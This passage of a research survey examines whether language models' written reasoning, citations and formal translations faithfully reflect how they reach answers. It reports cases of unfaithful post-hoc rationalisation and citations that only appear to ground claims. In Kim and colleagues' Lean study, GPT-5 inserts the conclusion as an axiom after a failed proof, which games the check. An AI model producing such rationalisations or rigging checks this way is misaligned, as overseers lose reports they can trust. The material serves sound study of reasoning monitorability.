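The most common remedy is to let the model reason in free text and impose the format only at the end. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls. The first answers the question with no mention of a format, and the second sees that whole response and converts it to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly over a single structured response in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in two. Turning on hidden thinking improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11.

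Fan asked for both stages in a single response, which raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single response. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding.

These methods protect the answer, but they may make the reasoning field less faithful. Suppose a model's free response to the courier question is "4 × £3 = £11. £11 + £5 = £17", where two errors cancel out. A second call that has to fill in a reasoning field may well write "4 × £3 = £12. £12 + £5 = £17". The answer is the same and the reasoning is sound, but it isn't the reasoning that led to the answer. The second call might also drop an abandoned attempt or a remark about last time's price, and someone reading only the JSON couldn't tell.

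Conversion seems to change more than the layout. Tam and colleagues found that it occasionally introduced errors into Llama 3 8B's answers. Lee and colleagues had five models write prose and then convert it to LaTeX. Even after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, a judge model scored the converted texts 0.5 to 6.9 points lower than texts written freely. Conversion can presumably also make a derivation look better than the original.

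A safer method is to keep the free response as the record of the reasoning and use an ordinary program to copy the answer into its field. Ray did something similar with the calendar entries, using a program to repackage the model's existing output, and accuracy stayed at 91.5%. The preserved reasoning may still be unfaithful, but the conversion hasn't changed it.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

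An answer-first format makes a model write reasoning for an answer it has already given. Developers sometimes do this deliberately to make training data. In an extreme case of post-hoc rationalisation, they take questions that have good answers but no worked reasoning, show a model each question with its answer, and ask for a chain of thought that leads from one to the other.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly such chains depend on the supplied answer. Their lexical measure is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain. Their probabilistic measure is how much easier the answer becomes to predict once the chain is known. The third, trajectory anchoring, is the average over all tokens in the chain of

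H(next token | q, chain so far) − H(next token | q, a, chain so far)

where H is entropy, the model's uncertainty. If seeing the answer makes the model much surer of what to write next, the answer is steering the chain.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The researchers compared this with a method that makes the model write a skeleton first. The skeleton is a list of steps with labels such as "plan", "inference" and "evaluation", which describe what to do without giving results, for example "calculate the ratio". The model then writes the full chain from the skeleton. On a common scale, where lower means less dependence on the answer, the results were:

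| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told not to reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told so more forcefully | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made the chains look slightly less dependent on it, but the answer influenced the writing more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear and so keep it in mind. The analogy fits the results, but they didn't look inside the model for signs that it was monitoring for the answer. The skeleton reduced all three kinds of dependence.

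Chains written this way can also be poor training material, because a model trained on them must later reason without the answer. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of a set of competition problems before training and 33.3% after training on ordinary backward chains. After training on skeleton-based chains, it solved 40.0%, or 44.2% when a model specially trained to write them produced the chains. Some of the drop must come from the training questions, which included little competition mathematics.

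The skeleton doesn't make the chains faithful, because the model still sees the answer while it writes both the skeleton and the chain. In these experiments the answers came from a different model, Qwen3-Max, so the chains can't have produced them. Two judge models still rated the skeleton-based chains as more self-contained derivations than the ordinary ones, so the method also makes backward reasoning harder to recognise by reading.

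## Does isolating each step make reasoning more faithful?

Even when a schema puts the reasoning field first, the model can read the question as it fills in the answer. A developer can prevent this by splitting the work into separate calls and leaving the question out of the call that produces the answer.

### Cutting the direct arrow

With tags and field names, the question q can still affect the answer a both directly and through the chain c. Using two separate calls removes the direct arrow from q to a in the causal graph. The first call generates c from q, and the second generates a from c alone, so the probability of the answer is p(a | c) instead of p(a | q, c).

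Jia and colleagues' condition that the question adds no information about the answer once the chain is known, I(q; a | c) = 0, now holds exactly for any model. In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic problems, for instance, hiding the first expression would leave the model only the middle one to work from, though it could still get the last step wrong.

In the courier example, the second call might receive "4 kg at £3 per kilogram, plus £5" and return £17. Its input doesn't include the customer's remark that the parcel cost £17 last time. But the first call's input does, and the remark may be why the model wrote 4 kg. The first call could even write "£17, as before", which the second would copy. So hiding the question forces the answer to come from the chain, but the chain can still be a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached. If the question is well known, the second call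 might also identify it from the chain and return a memorised answer.

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) builds this restriction into training. The model writes a chain of limited length, then answers from the chain alone. Training raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 19.6% to 57.1%, and on average the model came within about 3–4 points of a version that could also see the question. Damaging the chain lowered the probability of the answer more than it did in the version that saw the question, so the model relied more heavily on its chain. The model could in principle learn to pass the answer along in a code, but the paper argues that a penalty for drifting from the original model's writing discourages this in practice.

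### Subquestions in separate contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into subquestions and answer each one in a new context, without the original question. For "Could Scooby Doo fit in a kangaroo pouch?", the subquestions are what kind of animal Scooby Doo is, how big a Great Dane is, and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. If a subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model copies that answer into it. Finally, the model sees the original question again, along with all the subquestions and their answers, and picks an option.

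The researchers compared this method with ordinary chains of thought and with a version that wrote the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. The single-context version shows what the layout does without the isolation. They used one model, with the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They reused Lanham and colleagues' tests of cutting the reasoning short and planting mistakes, and also tried suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt:

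| Measure | Ordinary chain | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cuts (area over the curve, in points) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |

Compared with ordinary chains, the layout alone had mixed effects. Planted mistakes changed three times as many answers, but sensitivity to cuts in the reasoning barely rose, and the model followed the user's wrong suggestion more often. Separate contexts did better than ordinary chains on all three tests. They gave the lowest accuracy of the three methods on normal prompts, but the highest when the user suggested a wrong answer.

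The form of the subanswers may explain part of the increase with planted mistakes. When the question is which of two bands formed first, each subanswer is just a year, and changing one can reverse the result. An ordinary chain has more reasoning around each fact, which may help the model recover from a mistake.

When the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, it can't use anything from the original question that the subquestion doesn't repeat. A user's guess that Scooby Doo would fit therefore can't affect the model's estimate of the size of a pouch, unless the subquestion includes the guess. But the model reads the guess before it chooses the subquestions, and again before it gives the final answer. The original question can therefore influence the final answer directly, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

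### Selecting premises, then drawing inferences

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes an earlier system that hides the question from more of the steps. It is designed for questions that come with a list of relevant statements. A selection model reads the question and the list, and returns only the labels of the statements to use, such as "sent 3". A program replaces the labels with the statements. An inference model is given only those statements and writes an inference from them. The system adds this inference to the list and repeats the process.

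In one example, the question is how to reduce air traffic congestion at an airport. The selection model first picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The selection model then adds the statement that more pathways usually mean less congestion, and the inference model concludes that more runways usually mean less congestion.

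After each step, another model, the "halter", checks whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter receives the inference and the answer options, without the question, and picks the option closest to the inference. Here it picks the option of increasing the number of runways.

The selection model can return only labels, so every premise should come from the list or from an earlier inference. The system used made-up facts in at most 1% of problems on two versions of a science test. A model that wrote its proof and answer in one pass used them in 10% of problems on one version and 60% on the other.

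The design doesn't guarantee that an inference follows from its premises, as Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge. It also doesn't guarantee an even-handed selection, because the selection model receives the question and could pick only statements that lead to an answer it was already likely to give.

To check whether the system used its reasoning, the researchers supplied statements from an unrelated science problem. The one-pass model still answered 30.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.4% for the researchers' system. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among four options would give about 25%, and their system could decline to answer.

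A second test used true-or-false logic puzzles and removed the facts, leaving only the rules. The one-pass model's accuracy hardly changed, falling from 65.4% to 61.2%, so it can't have relied much on the facts. The isolated system fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, mostly because it answered "Unknown" 69.7% of the time. It must have got nearly all of the remaining puzzles right, so the rules alone were probably enough to solve some puzzles.

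### Handing the last step to a solver

A developer can also take the final step away from the language model altogether. In the method that Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) describe in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a language model translates the question into a program with comments, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. For the courier question, the model might write:

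```python
import math
weight = 3.6
billed = math.ceil(weight)  # round up to whole kilograms
price = 3 * billed + 5
print(price)
```

The program prints 17. If we change the rate from 3 to 4, it prints 21. We know without an experiment that the answer depends on the written steps, because the software runs only the code. Lyu and colleagues therefore call their method faithful by construction.

This guarantee covers only the link from the code to the answer. The comments don't affect the output, and Lyu and colleagues didn't require them to match the code in their main experiments. There is also no guarantee that the code translates the question correctly. Rounding up was the model's choice, and the remark about last time's price may have prompted it.

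Now suppose that the model has settled on £17 before it writes any code. It could work backwards:

```python
billed = (17 - 5) / 3
price = 3 * billed + 5
print(price)
```

This prints 17.0. The answer still follows from the program, but only because the model wrote the answer into it. A reader would probably notice the 17 in the second program, but couldn't tell from the first that the model rounded up because of the remark. To find out, we could change the remark to say that the parcel cost £15.80 last time and ask for a new program. If the new program charged by exact weight, the remark must have influenced the model's translation.

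The model can also generate facts to fit an answer. One of Lyu and colleagues' examples asks whether a pear would sink in water. The language model supplies densities of 0.6 g/cm³ for the pear and 1 g/cm³ for water, and the solver only compares them. If the model had started from the answer that pears float, it could have written any density below 1 g/cm³ for the pear.

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines programs that models wrote for constraint problems after reasoning in prose. The prose sometimes already contains the solution, so an audit compares the prose with the program and its output. Among other faults, the audit checks for programs that print an answer without computing it.

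*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and claims that its reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. But correctness and faithfulness are separate here too. The program still produces the answer when one of its formulas is wrong, and even a correct program doesn't show how the model arrived at its translation. Logic-LM also uses an interpreter, which may be another language model, to put the solver's result into words, and that step can go wrong too.

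### When the translation contains the conclusion

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models build a chosen conclusion into their translation of a problem into formal logic. The test used 303 problems, each with premises and a conclusion to prove or refute. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to translate each problem into Lean and write a proof. Lean treats the translated premises as axioms, whether or not they match the original text.

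When the models translated and proved in a single response, cheating was rare. In some runs, the researchers told them which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Even then, the models usually reported failure when the evidence didn't support that answer. Among 124 wrong verdicts with valid proofs, a judge model found a bad translation in only 29, though it missed some bad translations elsewhere.

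The researchers then split the task into two stages, first translating the problem and then proving the conclusion from the translation. In 107 of 909 runs, GPT-5 added axioms of its own during the second stage, often after a proof had failed. The added axiom was most often the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms, but it mistranslated some premises in the first stage.

In one problem, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires another rule that connects Tokyo with those Games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't prove the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported "Uncertain" even though Lean had accepted the resulting proof. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which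 made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Lean accepted this proof too, and DeepSeek-R1 answered "True".

Kim and colleagues conclude that separating the stages moves the problem without solving it. But their separation removed little information. The second-stage prompt still included the original problem in words, and the model had to rewrite the whole file, including the axioms it was told not to change. If a program had inserted only the proof into the original file, GPT-5 couldn't have added its axioms. This wouldn't have prevented DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which happened earlier. Hiding the conclusion while the model translates the premises might help, but the translations of the premises and the conclusion might then use different names for the same thing.

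### Checking one step at a time

A single faulty formula can ruin the translation of a whole problem. To reduce this risk, *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) has a language model reason in words and uses a theorem prover to check each step separately. The model lists its steps, cites the premises or earlier steps that support each one, and judges the conclusion true, false or uncertain. The system then translates each step and its supports into logic, and the prover, Prover9, checks whether the step follows. If the model's verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 also tries to prove or refute the conclusion from the original premises and the steps that passed. The system leaves verdicts of true or false unchanged.

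Canoğlu and Qara compared this hybrid with ordinary chains of thought and with translating the whole problem at once. These are averages over five recent models:

| Problem set | Ordinary chain | Whole problem translated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (written by experts) | 80.9% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| ProverQA (6–9 steps) | 65.0% | 71.5% | 78.8% |
| ProofWriter (synthetic, 1–5 steps) | 87.0% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
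| PrOntoQA (synthetic, 5 steps) | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The hybrid scores well, but its design doesn't guarantee faithful answers. The prover changed the verdict in only 378 of 4,085 runs. In nearly all the others, the final verdict came from the model, which had seen the whole question. Canoğlu and Qara say they don't assume the validated steps explain the model's internal reasoning.

The check is still useful for finding bad reasoning. On ProofWriter, the model's own verdict was right 91.3% of the time when every step passed, compared with 65.5% when only some did. The figures for ProverQA were 65.3% and 57.1%. On ProverQA, models often wrote valid steps but stopped too early and answered "uncertain".

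The check also depends on each translation being accurate. When the prover changed a verdict, the new one was right in 326 cases and wrong in 52. In 41 of the wrong ones, the translated premises contradicted one another, and in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Mistranslating an exclusive "either … or" can create such a contradiction.

### What isolation costs

In a 2023 study by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Some subquestions didn't make sense without the original question, and some sets of subanswers supported more than one option. The researchers weren't sure whether further training would remove the trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy. The figure is for one old model, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy current models would lose.

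Creswell and Shanahan's system scored much higher than the one-pass model, but it also had the halter and a search over alternative lines of reasoning. When given the same additions, a model that wrote whole proofs scored 85.4% on the logic puzzles, compared with 88.1% for their system, and 76.2% on the harder science questions, compared with 72.9%. So isolating each step had no consistent effect on accuracy in these 2022 experiments, which used 7-billion-parameter models.

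Solvers improved accuracy at first. With OpenAI's Codex model, Lyu and colleagues' method beat ordinary chains on 9 of 10 datasets. The average gain was 18.1 points on logical inference and 1.9 to 4.4 points on the other kinds of task. In Canoğlu and Qara's 2026 results, translating the whole problem still helped on ProverQA and ProofWriter but did worse than ordinary chains on FOLIO, whose wording is more natural.

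Newer models have narrowed the gap on some easier problems. GPT-5 Nano scored 96.0% on ProofWriter with ordinary chains and 99.1% with whole-problem translation. The gap was larger on ProverQA, where it scored 59.0% and 69.5%, respectively. Most of the five models are small, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

Models have also become much better at writing translations that software can run. In 2023, *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* reported that CodeLlama-13B produced a translation that software could parse for 0.33% of ProofWriter problems, and for 71.33% after instruction training. In Kim and colleagues' single-response tests, 98–99% of GPT-5's Lean files compiled. Syntax is no longer the main obstacle for strong models, although the tasks and languages in these tests differ and a file that compiles may still misstate the problem.

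Many everyday questions still don't suit a solver. *FLARE* (2024) gives the example "Do all parts of the aloe vera plant taste good?" A program could store the model's opinion of each part and combine the results, but the model would still make the judgement that matters during translation. Canoğlu and Qara's system handles only first-order logic, so reasoning about time or arithmetic would need a different translator and solver. Creswell and Shanahan's system needs someone to supply the relevant statements in advance.

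Isolation also takes more computation than an ordinary chain, which needs one call to the model. Creswell and Shanahan's system calls a selection model, an inference model and usually the halter at every step, and searching over alternatives multiplies the number of calls. In the hybrid system, models proposed 4.4 steps per problem on average across the three harder sets, and each step needs its own translation and a run of the prover. Canoğlu and Qara suggest sharing one translation across all the steps of a problem. This would take less computation, but a mistake in the translation could then affect every step.

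## What can be checked in a retrieve, reason, answer format?

Creswell and Shanahan's system needs someone to supply the relevant statements in advance. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates this step. A search program ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match the question and places the best few in the model's input. The model then answers from those passages, often with a numbered citation after each claim. An operator can update the system's information by changing the collection instead of retraining the model.

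Because the evidence is in the prompt, a checker can compare each step of the reasoning with the passage it cites. But the model also stored many facts in its weights during training, known as its memory or parametric knowledge. It can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. So a checker can tell whether a passage supports a claim, but can't tell from the output alone whether the model used that passage to reach it.

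### A format with four fields

In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a method called CRAFT to train small language models to answer multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one document. The model receives the question and a set of documents that have already been retrieved, including distractors that resemble the relevant ones. Search agents, by contrast, choose their own queries. The model then writes a plan, a list of the documents it will rely on, its reasoning and its answer, each in its own tagged field.

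Suppose the question is "In which country was the architect of the Alder Street Library born?" Document 2 names the architect as Ingrid Vall, and document 5 gives her birthplace as Bergen, Norway. (The example is invented.) A model might write:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Plan | Who designed the library? Where was that person born? |
| Documents | 2, 5 |
| Reasoning | Ingrid Vall designed the library (document 2). She was born in Oslo (document 5), which is in Norway. |
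| Answer | Norway |

The answer is right, but document 5 has Bergen, not Oslo. A judge model checks four links in the trace and scores each one 0 or 1:

| Link | Condition for passing | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to reasoning | The reasoning follows the planned subquestions in order | 1 |
| Documents to reasoning | The reasoning cites at least one document, and none outside the list | 1 |
| Reasoning to answer | The answer follows from the reasoning | 1 |
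| Grounding | The cited documents support the claims in the reasoning | 0 |

The audit score is the average, 0.75, while the answer score is 1.

In a worse, real case from Liu and colleagues, the model had to find out who created *MacGruder and Loud*, that person's nationality, and the average income in that country. The untrained model identified Aaron Spelling as the creator, but confused him with Lorraine Crosby and concluded that he was English. It then gave the average American income, from a document it hadn't listed. The answer of $59,039 was right, but the trace failed all four checks.

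The document list constrains the model less than Creswell and Shanahan's selection step, which gave the inference model only the selected statements. In CRAFT, every document stays in the prompt, so the model can list documents 2 and 5 and still take a fact from document 8. The second check will detect this only if the model cites document 8.

### How CRAFT scores a trace

During training, CRAFT adds up four scores, each between 0 and 1:

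reward = format + citation + answer + audit

The format score is 1 if all the tags are present and in the right order. The citation score is 1 if the model's document list exactly matches the benchmark's list of needed documents, 0.5 if the lists overlap and 0 otherwise. The answer score is 1 if the answer matches an accepted one, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. A trace with a broken format also gets 0 for citation and answer, but can still earn the audit score.

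The library trace would get 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 3.75 out of 4. The training algorithm compares it with seven other traces the model wrote for the same question. If those all scored 4, the false claim about Oslo would put this trace about two and a half standard deviations below the average, and training would discourage it. If four of the seven instead had wrong answers and scored 3, this trace would be above average, and training would make it more likely.

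The citation score also closes a loophole in the second check. A model that listed every document would always pass that check, because it could never cite one outside its list, but it would get only 0.5 for citation. Computing the score requires knowing which documents the question needs, and outside a benchmark nobody knows that or the correct answer. An operator can still check the format and the four links, but without the citation score, a model can pass the second check by listing every document.

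### Five templates, before and after training

Liu and colleagues tested the full template and four shorter ones on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the results on MuSiQue, the hardest of their three sets of multi-hop questions. "Right" is the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted one. "Consistent" is the share of traces that the judge passed in its overall verdict. Liu and colleagues call this Faithfulness, but it measures trace consistency.

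| Fields | Right, untrained | Right, trained | Consistent, untrained | Consistent, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, documents, reasoning, answer | 35.83% | 53.13% | 58.47% | 83.87% |
| Documents, reasoning, answer | 34.24% | 51.31% | 66.15% | 82.49% |
| Plan, reasoning, answer | 39.11% | 51.86% | 68.47% | 84.60% |
| Reasoning, answer | 38.41% | 48.02% | 76.53% | 83.17% |
| Answer only | 31.43% | 49.95% | – | – |

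After training, accuracy was only 3.18 percentage points higher with the full template than with the answer-only one. The gap was similar on HotpotQA (64.06% against 59.80%) but much larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA (78.23% against 60.34%).

The consistency scores for different templates can't be compared directly, because a judge can check a link only if the trace includes both of the parts it connects. The full template has four links to check. Dropping the plan or the document list leaves three, and a trace with only reasoning and an answer has two. Suppose each link has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others. Then all four links will be sound in 66% of full traces, and both links will be sound in 81% of the shortest traces, even though the model reasons equally well in both cases. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for the high scores of shorter templates before training.

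A fairer comparison would use only the reasoning-to-answer and grounding checks, which all four reasoning templates share. Even then, the model writes different things under different templates. If it writes a plan, for instance, it may make more claims that a judge can fault.

### Does the judge agree with people?

Two annotators applied the four checks to 500 traces that the trained model had written for MuSiQue questions. On average, they agreed with the judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 93.0% of the time, with a mean Cohen's κ of 0.78. (κ corrects for chance agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.) But most traces passed, so high agreement can hide many missed failures. The last column, worked out from the published counts, shows how often the judge passed a link that the annotators had failed:

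| Link | Agreement | κ | Failures the judge missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to reasoning | 94.2% | 0.81 | 15 of 93 (16%) |
| Documents to reasoning | 90.0% | 0.70 | 33 of 113 (29%) |
| Reasoning to answer | 96.2% | 0.86 | 9 of 80 (11%) |
| Grounding | 91.6% | 0.75 | 25 of 108 (23%) |

Agreement was lowest on whether the reasoning used only the listed documents. This is also the easiest part to check without a language model, since an ordinary program can compare the document numbers in the two fields. Checking grounding requires reading the text, and the judge missed almost a quarter of grounding failures.

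The annotators assessed the four links, but the consistency scores come from a separate overall verdict that the judge gives after considering them. This verdict seems more lenient than requiring all four links to pass. The annotators passed the documents-to-reasoning link in 77.4% of the traces, so by their standard at most 77.4% could have passed all four, yet the reported consistency score is 83.87%. The sample is small enough for chance to explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

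A judge model's prior knowledge can also distort its verdicts. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, had GPT-4o grade answers to questions about supplied passages, some of which were deliberately false. One passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home, and recommended motor oil and sandpaper. The expected answer to whether home treatment is possible was therefore yes. GPT-4o rejected a response that repeated the passage, on the grounds that the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, its agreement with human annotators was κ = 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the annotators.

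CRAFT's grounding check also requires the judge to compare a claim with a document and ignore what it knows about the subject. In the toothache case, a judge rejected a response that the passage supported. A judge might also accept a true claim that the cited document doesn't contain, which is the kind of claim a model would produce from memory.

### How many right answers had a failed trace?

With the full template, the untrained model answered 35.83% of MuSiQue questions correctly, and 58.47% of its traces were consistent. As in the four-way table of answers and reasoning, these two averages only bound the share of responses with a right answer and a failed trace. If a is the share of right answers and s is the share of consistent traces, that share lies between max(0, a − s) and min(a, 1 − s).

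For the untrained model, this range runs from 0% to 35.83%. Every right answer could have had a consistent trace, or none of them could. The table gives the range for several of Liu and colleagues' results, including two on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles that they didn't use in training:

| Model and questions | Right | Consistent | Right answer, failed trace |
|---|---|---|---|
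| 7B untrained, MuSiQue | 35.83% | 58.47% | 0–35.83% |
| 7B trained, MuSiQue | 53.13% | 83.87% | 0–16.13% |
| 7B untrained, MultiHopRAG | 56.59% | 19.02% | 37.57–56.59% |
| 7B trained, MultiHopRAG | 63.45% | 48.73% | 14.72–51.27% |
| 3B trained without a document list, MuSiQue | 31.88% | 0.75% | 31.13–31.88% |
| 0.5B trained without a plan, MuSiQue | 0.00% | 90.76% | 0% |

On MuSiQue, at most 35.83% of responses combined a right answer with a failed trace before training, and at most 16.13% did after. The actual share could still have risen, since it may have started near zero. On MultiHopRAG, the averages imply that at least 37.57% of the untrained model's responses, or about two-thirds of its right answers, had this problem.

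For small models, answer accuracy and the judge's pass rate for traces can differ widely. The 0.5-billion-parameter model never gave an exactly right answer on MuSiQue, yet the judge passed 90.76% of its traces. The 3-billion-parameter model got almost a third of its answers right, but hardly any of its traces passed. Those traces failed mostly because of formatting, since only 1.5% of the model's traces in a separate sample had the required format. A trace can therefore fail because of a missing tag rather than bad reasoning.

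Measuring how often right answers had failed traces requires a count of responses classified by both answer and trace. The paper describes individual cases, such as the Spelling question, but doesn't give this count, although the researchers had both scores for every response.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tests whether the written trace is consistent and supported by the documents, not whether it matches the computation inside the model. A joint count wouldn't remove this limit, because a model that remembered the answer could write a plan to suit it, list the documents that agree with it and pass all four checks.

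### Citations added after the fact

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation from a faithful one. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful only if it is correct and the document also influenced the statement.

Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from the document. If the model drew the answer from its training and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. Some systems post-rationalise by design, writing the answer first and then searching for passages to cite.

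To test for it, the researchers used Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG. Its standard procedure is to write an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase from a cited statement, typically two to four tokens long, appended it to a different document, and asked the question again. An unrelated document that ends with "Emperor penguin" is no evidence about penguins, so the model shouldn't cite it for a claim about them.

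Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalisation is common, but note that they couldn't verify their test's assumption that the added phrase doesn't change how the model produces its answer.

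Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted phrase. For relevant but uncited documents, planting the phrase moved the citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, the dataset Wallat and colleagues used. The rates on three other datasets were 9.1%, 14.8% and 2.9%. The model, the prompt and the method of choosing phrases all differed from the original study, and any of these differences could explain why the rates are so much lower than 57%.

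The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another claim. When any citation of the altered document counted, the rates were 79–90%, but the researchers had chosen these documents because the model cited them before the change. When they counted only citations attached to the claim they had copied from, the effect was 10.6–19.7 points.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. This is a bad citation, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article, which was still in the prompt, and then chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the claim's words were in the altered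 passage, so the model may have been following the instruction to answer from the passages.

Evidence from a model's activations supports the idea that citing can be partly separate from answering. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones affected whether the model cited. With a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, citing depended heavily on a match between "Uganda" in the document and in the question. The model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

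van Dort and Heuss then amplified the components involved by 20%. This restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on whether the answers were right. The main experiment used one small model and very simple questions, so longer answers may work differently.

### Removing a passage

A more direct way to test whether a document influenced an answer is to remove it. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that answers a question with all the documents, removes one, answers again and compares the results. It repeats this for every document and computes

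influence = 0.8 · (change in the answer) + 0.2 · (change in the citations)

Each change is 1 minus the overlap between the two versions, measured as the share of all their distinct words, or citations, that appear in both. The system then gives each document one of four labels:

| | High influence | Low influence |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited but influential | Low influence |

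The labels help separate what a model cites from what affects it, but the threshold makes them hard to interpret. A document counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question, or a fixed minimum if that is higher. Unless the minimum applies, at least half the documents will count as influential. With ten documents and a limit of two citations, at least three uncited documents will then be labelled influential whatever the model did. In Faizan and Alharthi's worked example, seven were. The score also rises if the model rewords its answer without changing the facts.

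The test also takes a lot of compute. With ten documents, the model has to answer each question 11 times. Faizan and Alharthi switched the test off when they ran their system on 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate of unused citations.

If we remove a document and the answer changes, the document mattered. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, as it is when we delete a step from a chain of thought. If the model still answers "Norway" without document 5, it may have relied on that document the first time and on its memory or another document the second.

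### Altering a passage

Wallat and colleagues proposed but didn't test another condition for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it another way. Altering a fact has an advantage over removing it, because the documents then support a different answer from the one in the model's memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on six models. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one in every passage and asked again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original. They discarded most cases where it gave both or neither.

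| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Models with 3 billion or more parameters cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for other claims, so a reader could infer almost nothing about where a claim came from by seeing that it had a citation. In this test, the cited passages no longer contained the remembered number.

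The rates depend on how the researchers altered the passages. They initially forgot to change the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could have 2029 in its text, and a model that used the title seemed to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. Qwen2.5-7B also still gave the original date more often after larger changes, 16.3% of the time when dates moved by 120–200 years compared with 4.6% when they moved by 2–5 years.

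That last result shows a problem with the labels. A model that normally reads the date from the passage may reject a date that is two centuries off, and the test will then wrongly classify the original claim as coming from memory, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. The opposite error is also possible, because a model might answer from memory when the passage matches its memory and defer to the passage when it doesn't. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims, and it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. For those 191, the test can't show whether the model had used the passages or its memory before the change.

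About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's responses contained the false number from the source, the number the model had learned in training, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages.

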